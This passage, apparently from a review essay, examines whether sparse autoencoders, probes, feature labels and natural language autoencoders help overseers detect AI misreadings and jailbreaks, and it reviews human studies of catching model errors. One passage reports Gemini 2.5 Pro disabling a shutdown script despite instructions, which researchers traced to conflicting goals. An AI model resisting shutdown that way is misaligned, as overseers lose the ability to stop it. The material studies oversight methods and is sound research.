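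A probe trained on labeled misreadings has a different objective, which is only to separate two groups. A difference of 1 is enough if other activity in that direction is small, even though the topic is ten times as strong.

Rahman found signs of this in the jailbreak tests. In the part of the activations that separates safe prompts from unsafe ones, one component accounted for 13% of the variance in the SAE's reconstruction, but 58% of the variance in what the reconstruction left out.

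Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The most common feature was active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the true features and the best found 43%. The features they found were mostly the common ones, so SAEs may miss features that would reveal a rare misreading.

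The features interfere with each other more than in the larger models discussed earlier because so many of them share so few dimensions. This probably made the test harder, but it doesn't fully explain the result, since the best design found 99.9% of the features when all were equally common.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations while keeping part of each SAE at or near random values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.69 on a standard test of detecting concepts from a few features, against 0.72 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing particular facts. The results show that a good benchmark score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. They don't show that SAEs learn nothing, because even the partly random SAEs could learn through their trained parts.

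### Detectors for images and robots

If reconstruction training discards the signal, also training the SAE on known errors should help keep it. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) did this for image classifiers in *FailSAE*. They trained an SAE in the usual way, trained a detector on its features, and then adjusted both together using images the classifier had got wrong.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a detector scored 0.646 using the raw activations and 0.702 using the ordinary SAE. Adjusting the SAE on known errors raised the score to 0.814. The best earlier method scored 0.776, so the SAE beat it only after this adjustment. Part of the gain may come from having many more adjustable weights, but the result suggests that an SAE can keep information about errors when it is trained to do so. This training requires someone to collect and label errors, and one of the main attractions of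 an ordinary SAE is that it doesn't need labels.

Sparse features also did well in simulated robots. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) introduced MIND, a monitor for models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. MIND uses only features that reliably match a concept from a prepared list, such as "gripper closing next" or "bowl grasped". In simulation with a model called π0.5, it caught 99% of failures, with false alarms on 3% of successful attempts. A monitor on the raw activations caught 95%, with false alarms on 6%. MIND also raised its alarm earlier, typically 10 steps after the failure began instead of 25. On a physical robot, neither monitor was clearly better than chance, partly because the operator stopped failing attempts within about two seconds.

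| Task | Model | AUROC with raw activations | AUROC with sparse features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict failure to name the right person | GPT-2 small | 0.929 | 0.927 |
| Detect jailbreaks | Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Detect jailbreaks | Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Detect jailbreaks | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Detect jailbreaks | Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |
| Predict errors on ImageNet photographs | CLIP-B/16 | 0.646 | 0.702, or 0.814 after training on errors |
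| Detect failed robot tasks in simulation | π0.5 | 0.988 | 0.991 |

The robot result is compatible with the reconstruction-based explanation. The researchers trained MIND's SAEs on recordings of the robots at work, where events such as a gripper closing happen in nearly every attempt. Features for these events greatly reduce the reconstruction error, so training tends to produce them. A chatbot's misreadings are much more varied, and each kind may be rare.

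### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Smith and colleagues wrote that their results on harmful requests alone would not have been enough to change their plans. But other groups had found that SAEs also did worse than simpler methods at steering models and at removing knowledge from them. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they do better. It stopped prioritizing research on improving SAEs, but kept them as a tool for investigating puzzling behaviour.

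In late 2025, the team followed the same reasoning when it turned more broadly to problems with measurable progress. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of features. It could not tell what an improvement on that measure meant for any practical use, and it learned much more from tasks such as detecting harmful requests. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* on 1 December, Nanda (2025) argued that such tasks should also connect to a concrete safety goal.

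One reader objected that scientific breakthroughs usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their work would be useful. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights and thinks some of the field should pursue it. But it expects that too many researchers will choose such work anyway, because they enjoy it.

In its best example of a simple method, the team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought showed that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown. Without that evidence, its behaviour could have been taken as a sign of self-preservation. When the researchers told it that the shutdown took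 priority, it always complied.

The model had written about the conflict, so reading its chain of thought and changing the prompt were enough to find and fix the problem, and a feature readout would have added little.

### Misreadings nobody has named

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defends SAEs by separating two kinds of task, an argument its authors first made in June 2025, a few months after the negative results. In most of the tests that SAEs lost, researchers named a concept in advance and used the SAE to detect, promote or remove it, which can be done in many other ways. In one such test, with 500 concepts, asking a language model whether a text contained a concept worked better than using an SAE.

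Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful when the researcher is trying to discover an unknown concept. Their main example is finding out what makes people click on a headline. An SAE provides thousands of candidate features. Researchers select those that predict clicks, have a language model describe them, and check the descriptions against the headlines. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting of a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

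Researchers can tolerate unreliable features because of the final check. A feature for "headlines about protests" may miss half of them, but once researchers have the description, they can label the headlines directly without the feature. If they instead use the feature as a detector, every protest headline it misses is an error.

Overseers often don't know which misreading to expect, so this argument favours SAEs for them when they have many past answers already marked right or wrong. They can then look for features that are more active on the wrong answers, just as researchers look for features that predict clicks. In the GPT-2 audit, this approach led the researchers to the word "keys", which nobody had suspected. The label's explanation for the failures was doubtful, but sorting the prompts by object confirmed that the word mattered.

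Sorting by object would also have revealed the problem without an SAE, since there were only eight objects. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that SAE features seemed good at finding problems nobody had named in advance, such as accidental patterns and wrong labels in datasets, but simpler methods gave similar results. An SAE may have more of an advantage with real requests, where there is no short list of things to sort by, but that would need a separate comparison.

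The argument is much weaker for a single new request. Suppose the tenant has just pasted in the lease and the amendment, and an overseer wants to know whether the model has understood them. The overseer has no answers marked right or wrong to show which active features matter, and no set of similar cases on which to check a feature's description. The SAE may also have no feature for the misreading, especially if the misreading is rare.

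An overseer can also train a probe to detect errors from examples of right and wrong answers, without specifying the kind of misreading. The probe on GPT-2's raw activations learned to predict failure this way, although its training labels did not mention "keys". Like other probes, it may miss kinds of error that are absent from its training examples. SAE features could help people work out what such a probe has learned.

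### Accurate alarms with wrong explanations

Rahman's InterpGuard combines the two methods. A probe on the raw activations flags suspicious prompts, with an AUROC of 0.957 on new jailbreak datasets, and an SAE then lists the most active concepts in each flagged prompt. For 98% of harmful prompts, at least one of the top ten concepts was related to safety, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the same is true of harmless prompts. Even if the labels are accurate, an overseer may learn nothing more from them than from reading the flagged prompt.

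Ahmed and colleagues did check whether their explanations were right. When MIND raised an alarm, a language model turned MIND's record of active concepts into a short note about what had gone wrong. For OpenVLA, a robot model, the alarms were good, with AUROCs between 0.89 and 1.00 on three sets of tasks. The notes mostly agreed with the record of concepts, but they named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. The researchers attribute this to gaps in the list of concepts.

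A detector's good performance therefore does not show that it helps people. Someone who relied on these notes to repair the robot would have looked for the wrong fault in about two out of three cases.

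## Tests of whether the labels can be trusted

The robot monitor's list of concepts was incomplete, but a label can mislead even when the right feature exists. The overseer sees only the label and has to trust that the feature is active when the label fits the input and inactive when it doesn't.

### How a label gets its score

Language models usually grade the labels that other language models write. Paulo and Belrose (2025) describe the usual tests in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. In simulation, the grader reads the label and predicts how strongly the feature is active on each token. In detection, it picks out the passages in which the feature is active. In fuzzing, it judges whether a highlighted token activates the feature.

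A label can score very well on these tests even when its feature misses most of what the label describes. Suppose the label is "threat of eviction", and 1,000 out of a million passages of ordinary text contain such a threat. The feature is active in 200 of those and nowhere else. A detection test mixes 50 passages where the feature is active with 50 where it is inactive. The grader finds a threat in each of the active ones. Only 800 of the 999,800 inactive passages contain a threat, so the 50 in the test will almost certainly contain none, and the label will score 100% even though the feature misses 80% of the threats.

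A label that is too broad also loses little of its score. If a feature for kitchen knives is labeled "weapons", and only one of the 50 inactive passages mentions a weapon, the label still scores 99%. An overseer who sees "weapons" beside a request for a recipe may wrongly conclude that the model mistook the cook for an attacker.

A low score is ambiguous too, because the label may be bad or the feature may have no pattern to describe. Paulo and Belrose therefore devised a test that doesn't use labels. The evaluator sees five short passages, four of which activate a feature to a similar degree, and must pick out the fifth. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers took the test themselves for 56 features from a very small model, SmolLM2 135M, and were right 65% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Almost any label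 for these last features would be a guess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated at 0.85 with the researchers' scores, so a model can do much of this checking.

People did better, at 78%, on the passages that activated the features most strongly. In a variant of the test, all five passages activated the feature, but one did so more strongly or more weakly than the rest. When four came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. Passages that activate a feature weakly must often look different from those that activate it strongly, so a label based on the strongest passages may not fit the weaker ones.

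### Features that stay inactive when they should not

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measured how often features miss text they should respond to. The researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature and had it write 10 similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. The procedure did not use labels, so a bad label could not lower the sensitivity score.

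Of 10,000 features sampled from an SAE with about a million, trained on Gemma 2 2B, 2,061 met the conditions for testing. Labels scored at least 0.9 for 1,347 of these, but 82 of the 1,347 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

The new passages might have been poor imitations, so the researchers ran a blind check on 62 that had failed to activate their feature. Human raters judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated the feature. Most of the failures were therefore due to the features, not to poor imitation.

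The 6% figure is probably too low for an overseer's purposes. The study tested only features that were active at least 15 times in two million tokens and stayed active when the researchers cut their passages to about 20 tokens. At this SAE size, these conditions excluded 79% of features. The study therefore covers common features that need little context, but a feature for a particular misreading of a lease would probably be rare and depend on several paragraphs.

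Larger SAEs also had less sensitive features. Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, so the larger SAEs missed about twice as many passages. One known cause is absorption, in which a "maths" feature stays inactive on algebra because a narrower "algebra" feature is active instead. Sparsity training encourages this because the penalty is smaller for one active feature than for two.

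An overseer watching for a warning sign, such as a feature for postponing, will miss the misreading if the feature stays inactive. An insensitive feature can also cause a false alarm when the overseer expects it to be active. In the tenant's case, an inactive "contract amendment" feature might suggest that the model overlooked the amendment, even though a narrower feature for lease amendments was active.

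People who know only the label will probably see more misses than these averages indicate. When Tian and colleagues added automatic labels to the instructions for writing new passages, the passages activated the features less often. They thought this was because some labels were too general.

### Coffee, coffins and climate change

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated some of Anthropic's best-known SAE demonstrations with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They reproduced the basic results. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

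Other labels were wrong. A feature in a later layer, labeled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", so it was also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. A "Morocco" feature responded to "morsel" and "morals", and one for exposure to "hazards or influential experiences" was active on a photographer's exposure settings. The most extreme example was a "climate change" feature that was active on almost 97% of all tokens.

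Each of these features responds to more than its label covers, which produces false alarms. An overseer checking how a model read a funeral director's email could see the label "references to coffee" and suspect a misreading, although the feature had only responded to some letters.

Some labels covered text that didn't activate the feature and missed text that did. For example, a feature labeled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone.

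Small differences between labels were also unreliable. For each of five coffee-related features in one layer, the researchers chose ten terms that fit its label. The feature with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five lists. Labels may therefore be of little help in noticing misreadings that depend on a fine distinction, such as whether the chair wants to open a discussion or postpone it.

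Ronge and colleagues looked for problems and reported examples, so their study does not show how common such labels are.

### Accurate labels for features that do not affect the answer

Even an accurate label describes only what activates a feature, not how the feature affects the model's output. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared their label scores with how useful their features were for steering, which means strengthening a feature to push the model's output towards a concept. An AI judge rated whether the output showed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

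The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of about 0.30, on a scale from −1 (they order every pair of SAEs differently) to 1 (they order every pair the same way). In about 65% of pairs, the SAE with better-scoring labels was also better for steering.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering considerably, but label scores did not predict which SAEs improved most (tau = −0.07). They conclude that the link between good labels and usefulness disappears for the most effective features. The result does not fully support that conclusion, because it concerns percentage improvement, and an SAE that already steered well had less room to improve.

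The study compares whole SAEs, but an overseer needs to know about one feature on one prompt. In May 2026, Anthropic described two features that were active when a model was asked what colour grass is. Both responded to passages about green and promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature seemed to be for writing colours as numerical codes. When the model was asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

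The researchers collected ten groups of three to five such look-alikes and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. On their scale, 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5. Claude scored 0.457, hardly better than guessing, when it saw only the passages that activate each feature, which are what most labels summarise. It scored 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promotes and the later features it influences. The groups were few and deliberately difficult.

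In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) worked out what features do from the model's weights alone. They converted each feature's direction into word scores to show which words it promotes. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of words, such as "trust", "trusted" and "distrust". They then removed 100 such features per layer, one at a time. In 88–100% of cases, this changed the score of the feature's top word more than removing a comparison feature did.

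The one-quarter figure depends on where Liu and Deng set their cut-offs, and one of their criteria required the words a feature promotes to be spelled alike. A feature for an abstract idea could fail that test and still be meaningful.

They also found features that influence the next layer's attention to earlier tokens. Removing one of these typically changed the relevant attention at least nine times as much as removing a comparison feature active at the same token.

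Such a feature could explain why the model quoted the lease and overlooked the amendment. But if it were labeled "section headings", the overseer would have no reason to look at it and would miss the cause. A correct label can also lead to a false alarm. For example, a "postponement" feature might be active on the secretary's email because "table" can mean "postpone", without influencing the reply.

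### Putting a person back into the labelling

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that automatic labelling relies on language models to check language models, with little human oversight. Their system, also called DECODE, shows a person the passages that activate a feature, labels from three different models, what those labels agree on, and three scores for each label.

The person then sorts features into five categories. A feature may be well explained, or it may be noisy, with no pattern in what activates it. Its labels may have missed a pattern in spelling or grammar, or a pattern in context, such as topic or tone. Finally, two features may divide a concept arbitrarily. In one pair, a person who read either label alone could not have known that one feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature.

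Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours on an SAE with 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B. They fully classified 85 to 106 features by hand, and a simple classifier extended their decisions to the rest. This classified 45–51% of features as well explained and 43–46% as noisy. If that is right, writing better labels would fix only a small share of the bad ones, because most of the problems are in the features themselves.

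To check the decisions, one of DECODE's designers classified 233 of the features more slowly, with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers scored the decisions using macro-F1, which is 1 if every feature is in the right category and weights rare and common categories equally.

| Who or what sorted the features | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed rules based on automatic scores | 0.36 |
| One expert, with the classifier's extensions | 0.37–0.41 |
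| One expert, decisions made by hand only | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert, classifier's extensions only | 0.23–0.29 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

The classifier therefore did a poor job of extending the hand classifications, and the finding that about half the features are well explained depends almost entirely on those extensions. The 0.62 for three experts would not hold for the whole SAE either, because the check used only features that at least one expert had classified by hand. It hardly tested the classifier's decisions on the other 16,151 features.

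Fixed rules based on automatic scores identified only 10% of the noisy features and classed 58% of them as well explained, while the experts identified 67–87%. An overseer who kept only features with high-scoring labels would therefore still have many labels that describe no real pattern.

The order in which people read the evidence may also matter. One expert looked at the models' agreed labels before the passages and later reversed three decisions. The other two read the passages first and did not have this problem. Three people are too few to settle whether order matters, but an overseer who reads the label "postponement" first might then see signs of it in an ordinary email.

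### Invented details in written descriptions

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a new description for every activation, so nobody can test its labels in advance. The descriptions also contain confabulations, or made-up details. Anthropic gives an example in which a description attributes the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that did not contain them.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. An AI judge split each description into separate claims and compared them with the text the model had read. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text.

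The same descriptions were still informative. Another AI judge, shown only the description, picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) offers one explanation, which is that a sentence can identify an activation well enough to earn the training reward without explaining what the activation does. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* describes an extreme case, an NLA whose initial training used implausible statements. That NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

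An overseer can easily check a claim about the prompt, such as that it mentions a white jacket, by searching the text. But if the claim is about the model's reasoning, such as that the model suspects a trick, there is no text to compare it with.

A model's misreadings are hard to tell apart from the NLA's confabulations. Suppose the description of the secretary's email contains "the chair wants to postpone the budget". The overseer can see that this is wrong, but not whether the model misread the email or the NLA made up the postponement. The judge that Lek and colleagues used would count the claim as a confabulation in both cases. Their percentages therefore count some accurate reports of what the model had inferred or misunderstood as confabulations, though probably too few to change the overall result.

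An overseer who discarded every claim that didn't match the text would lose the most useful ones. For example, the descriptions called an English-speaking user a native Russian speaker, which nothing in the user's message established. But an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had answered the message in Russian, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found other evidence that the model had made this assumption. The message mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when they changed the word to "champagne". This fits the descriptions that had mentioned Russian before the word appeared. They also found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

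Anthropic's researchers read NLA descriptions for recurring themes rather than relying on single claims. They do this because the NLA usually gets the general subject right even when it gets details wrong, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more often true. They then check what they find by changing the prompt, steering the model or inspecting the training data.

The earlier example of 10,000 requests with 100 misreadings shows how much counting only recurring claims could help. Suppose NLA descriptions mention 80 of the misreadings, but also describe a nonexistent one in 20% of the other requests. The overseer gets 80 true alarms and 1,980 false ones, so about 4% are right. If counting only recurring claims cut these to 60 true alarms and 198 false ones, about 23% would be right, but the overseer would miss 20 more misreadings. Recurrence is not independent confirmation,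 though, because neighbouring tokens often have similar activations and the NLA may make the same error several times.

Better training may reduce unsupported claims. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs by the standard method, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor uses the description to remove noise from an activation instead of producing the activation from the description alone. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims, but its reward still doesn't measure whether claims are true.

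Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims and built tests that are closer to an overseer's task. These include whether an NLA can reveal that a hint misled the model and whether it can expose something the model fabricated without saying so. Results on all their tests improved early in training, but results on some of these auditing tests worsened with longer training. Anyone training an NLA to catch misreadings should therefore use tests like these, rather than the reconstruction score, to decide when to stop.

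## Experiments on whether simple models and explanations help people catch mistakes

Even if a readout had no wrong labels or invented details, a person would still have to look at it, understand it and connect it with the answer being checked. Researchers have mostly studied this step on systems far simpler than a language model. Some of these systems have workings that fit on one screen and need no labels, so a faulty readout can't explain why people miss a mistake.

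### Predicting a model, trusting it and catching its mistakes

Seeing how a model works might help people predict its output, change how much they trust it, or help them catch its mistakes. Any one of these can happen without the others. An overseer who learns that a model always answers questions about leases with the customary notice period can predict those answers almost perfectly. But to catch the wrong answer the tenant received, the overseer must also notice that an amendment changed the notice period in this lease. An overseer who only trusts the model less will reject more wrong answers, but also more right ones.

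Prediction is the easiest of the three to score, because the correct response is whatever the model outputs. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out what simple models would output for a given input, and for a slightly changed version of it. Participants were less accurate when the calculation involved more operations. This supports using sparse models to help people predict outputs, but participants did not have to judge whether an output was right.

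### An apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the most direct test of sparsity. Its four experiments measured all three outcomes as 3,800 people used a model to help them estimate the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two facts about each apartment or eight, with its workings either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. The two-input model was

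price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Everyone saw all eight facts about every apartment. The researchers also built the two models to give the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for all but one of the test apartments. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the model looked rather than how good it was.

After practising on ten apartments, people went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would say, saw its price and then gave their own estimate. The first ten apartments were ordinary. These are the average results for them, from the version published in 2021:

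| What people saw | Error in predicting the model | Distance between their estimate and the model's price | Error in estimating the selling price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two inputs, workings visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, workings visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, workings hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, workings hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
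| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Sparsity clearly helped people predict the model's output. When people could see the model's workings, their error was about half as large with two inputs as with eight. People who saw the workings of the eight-input model predicted its output no better than people who didn't see them.

The results for trust were weaker. People said they were slightly more confident in the visible two-input model than in the hidden eight-input one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they did not follow the two-input model any more closely. They would have done better on these apartments by copying its prices.

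The last two apartments tested whether people would catch a large mistake. One, invented by the researchers, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, because it adds the full amount for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. Anyone who noticed the odd layout should have estimated well below that. People who could see the workings estimated about $1.43 million on average, compared with about $1.3 million for those who couldn't, so seeing the workings made people worse at correcting the mistake. The number of inputs made no detectable difference.

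People who saw the model's workings strayed slightly further from its prices than the others did on ordinary apartments, where the model was roughly right, but strayed less when it was badly wrong. They were therefore not simply more inclined to follow the model overall.

The other unusual apartment was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model priced it at $1.19 million. People with no model came closest to the true price, and people who saw a model's workings did worst. Having a model had reduced people's errors by more than a quarter for ordinary apartments, but here it pulled them towards a wrong answer.

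A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices reduced to a tenth, gave similar results, so people's unfamiliarity with New York apartment prices did not explain the first results. The slight gain in stated confidence did not reappear.

### Why visible workings made the mistake harder to see

In a third experiment, with 1,000 people, the loss disappeared. These people had estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two possible explanations for these results. One is information overload, in which people who see a model's workings have so much to look at that they overlook the strange layout. The other is that people may stay close to a number they have already given. In the earlier experiments, that number was their guess at the model's price, and those who understood the formula had guessed high. In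 the third experiment, it was their own first estimate of the apartment's price.

The fourth experiment separated these explanations. The researchers used only the two-input model and dropped the step in which people guessed the price it would predict. When an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, half of the 800 participants saw a message that pointed this out and asked them to take it into account.

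| What people saw | Estimate for 726 square feet (model: about $1.5 million) | Estimate for 350 square feet (model: about $1.1 million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workings visible, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Workings hidden, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Workings visible, with message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Workings hidden, with message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

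Without the message, the loss returned. On the larger apartment, people who saw the model's workings took about $70,000 off its price, while those who did not took off about $180,000. With the message, both groups took off about $230,000. The remaining difference on the smaller apartment was small enough to be due to chance.

The loss returned, which shows that it didn't depend on people having guessed the model's price beforehand. The effect of the message fits the overload explanation. By "overload", the researchers mean that the display drew attention away from the apartment, not that the three-number formula was too hard to work out. Seeing how the model reached its price may instead have made the price look justified. The experiments recorded people's estimates but not what they looked at or thought about, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

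Either way, a shorter readout may not solve the problem. People could follow a display with only two inputs, yet it still made them worse at correcting the model. An overseer who reads five accurate labels instead of two hundred might likewise spend the time understanding the labels and not reread the secretary's email.

The message worked more like an alarm than an explanation, and it helped whether or not people could see the model's workings. Unlike most real alarms, it appeared only on the two apartments the model had overpriced. People might have responded differently if six out of seven warnings had been false, as in the earlier example of 10,000 requests. The researchers also knew which combination to point out. They suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases, but many misreadings start from an ordinary input, such as a secretary wanting to table a budget.

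They also suggest asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model's, and hiding the model's workings until someone asks for them. An overseer could follow the first suggestion by deciding what the secretary wants before opening the readout, but that would take time on every request, including the 99% that the model reads correctly in the earlier example.

The visible formula did help the researchers, who saw that it valued bathrooms too highly and designed the three-bathroom apartment around that flaw. They had plenty of time and were looking for a weakness, whereas participants were pricing one apartment after another for a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50. Seeing a model's formula may therefore help people investigate the model but distract them when they check its answers one by one.

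The participants were members of the public using a linear formula that was the same for every apartment. A readout of a language model changes with each request and could show the misunderstanding itself, such as "the chair wants to postpone the budget". Such a statement might be easier to act on than a price per bathroom.

### Finding a cue that nobody has mentioned

In the apartment experiments, the flaw was visible on the screen. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied flaws that people could find only through an explanation. In their example, an engineer receives a model for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays and is not told that it has learned to rely on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

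The researchers created such models on purpose by adding a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as X-rays of children's hands. They counted a model as defective if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

They then tested three kinds of explanation. Heat maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect the answer. Concept scores measure how strongly an answer depends on a concept that someone has named and illustrated with examples, much as a probe does. The third method lists the training images that most influenced the answer.

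In the experiment with people, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, judged models that identify dog breeds. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible irrelevant cues. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, with warning | Defective model, with warning |
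| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked when people did not know about the cue, and that only concept scores worked when they did. That is right if working means getting people to reject the defective model, since the only median rating below 3 is the 2 for concept scores with a warning. But even without a warning, heat maps and concept scores both lowered the defective model's rating by a point and left the sound model's at 4, so they did help people tell the two apart. Still, a rating of 3 indicates only doubt, and a hospital might use a model that its engineer has doubts about.

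The results for the list of training images show why measuring trust is a poor substitute for measuring detection. Without a warning, people who saw the list also rated the defective model lower than people with no explanation did. But they rated the sound model just as low, so the list had made them more sceptical without making them better at spotting the fault. A test with only defective models would have made the list look helpful.

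Concept scores, like probes, can only test for a cue that someone has already thought of. When the list of concepts left out the cue, the researchers could not tell sound models from defective ones by comparing their scores.

Heat maps do not require anyone to name a concept, but they produced false alarms. The researchers compared heat maps of dog photographs containing the tag with an ideal map that marked only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, the maps scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for models that relied on the tag, depending on the method, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for models that ignored it. The maps highlighted the tag almost regardless of whether it affected the answer, so an engineer who trusted them could have rejected a good model.

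*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responded within the year, saying in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues after all. It proposes a measure for comparing every type of explanation on this task. The measure can show that explanations contain information about an unknown cue, as the one-point differences in the ratings also suggest, but it takes a study with people to find out whether they would notice that information.

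### Doubting a chatbot and accepting its answer anyway

More recent experiments use chatbots rather than price formulas and image classifiers. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 77 people used a chatbot to rank items by their importance for survival, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted plausible but false information in the chatbot's responses. They recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and copying, and checked how much of the false information ended up in the participants' final answers.

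They distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. Overreliance means accepting the model's output when it is wrong. A person can distrust a chatbot and still paste its answer, and a questionnaire about trust would not measure that reliance.

People who let fewer errors through tended to read the task carefully at the start and to edit what they pasted. Those who let more through often skipped that reading, copied whole sections and kept returning to the chatbot's response. Some of them hesitated over a false statement and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but then accepted the statement.

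This last pattern matters most for readouts. These people already had the doubt that a warning is supposed to create, but it was not enough, perhaps because they raised it with the same system that had made the mistake. An overseer who asks the chatbot whether it understood the secretary could have the same problem. A readout would need to give the overseer something to check outside the conversation, such as what "table" means in Britain.

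The study did not test explanations or readouts. The behaviours are only correlated with overreliance, so making people read the task more carefully might not reduce their errors. The researchers set the time limits so that participants would need the chatbot's help, which probably encouraged copying. In their review of ways to reduce overreliance, Liu and colleagues list explanations but warn that they can backfire. They also note that forcing people to think before accepting an answer can lead them to reject good ones.

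### Recognising sparse features in pictures

Unlike these studies, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) used sparse features taken from inside a neural network, although it tested a more basic skill than catching errors. The researchers recruited 481 people for three online experiments and analysed the responses of the 392 who passed the attention checks and other requirements.

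On each trial, people saw nine images that strongly activated one unit of an image-recognition network and nine that hardly activated it. They then chose which of two new images also activated the unit strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. The units were single neurons for one group and, for the other, patterns that the researchers extracted from the activations of a whole layer using non-negative matrix factorisation. Like an SAE, this method rebuilds activations from a small dictionary of parts, but it can only add parts, not subtract them.

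| Experiment | Network | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
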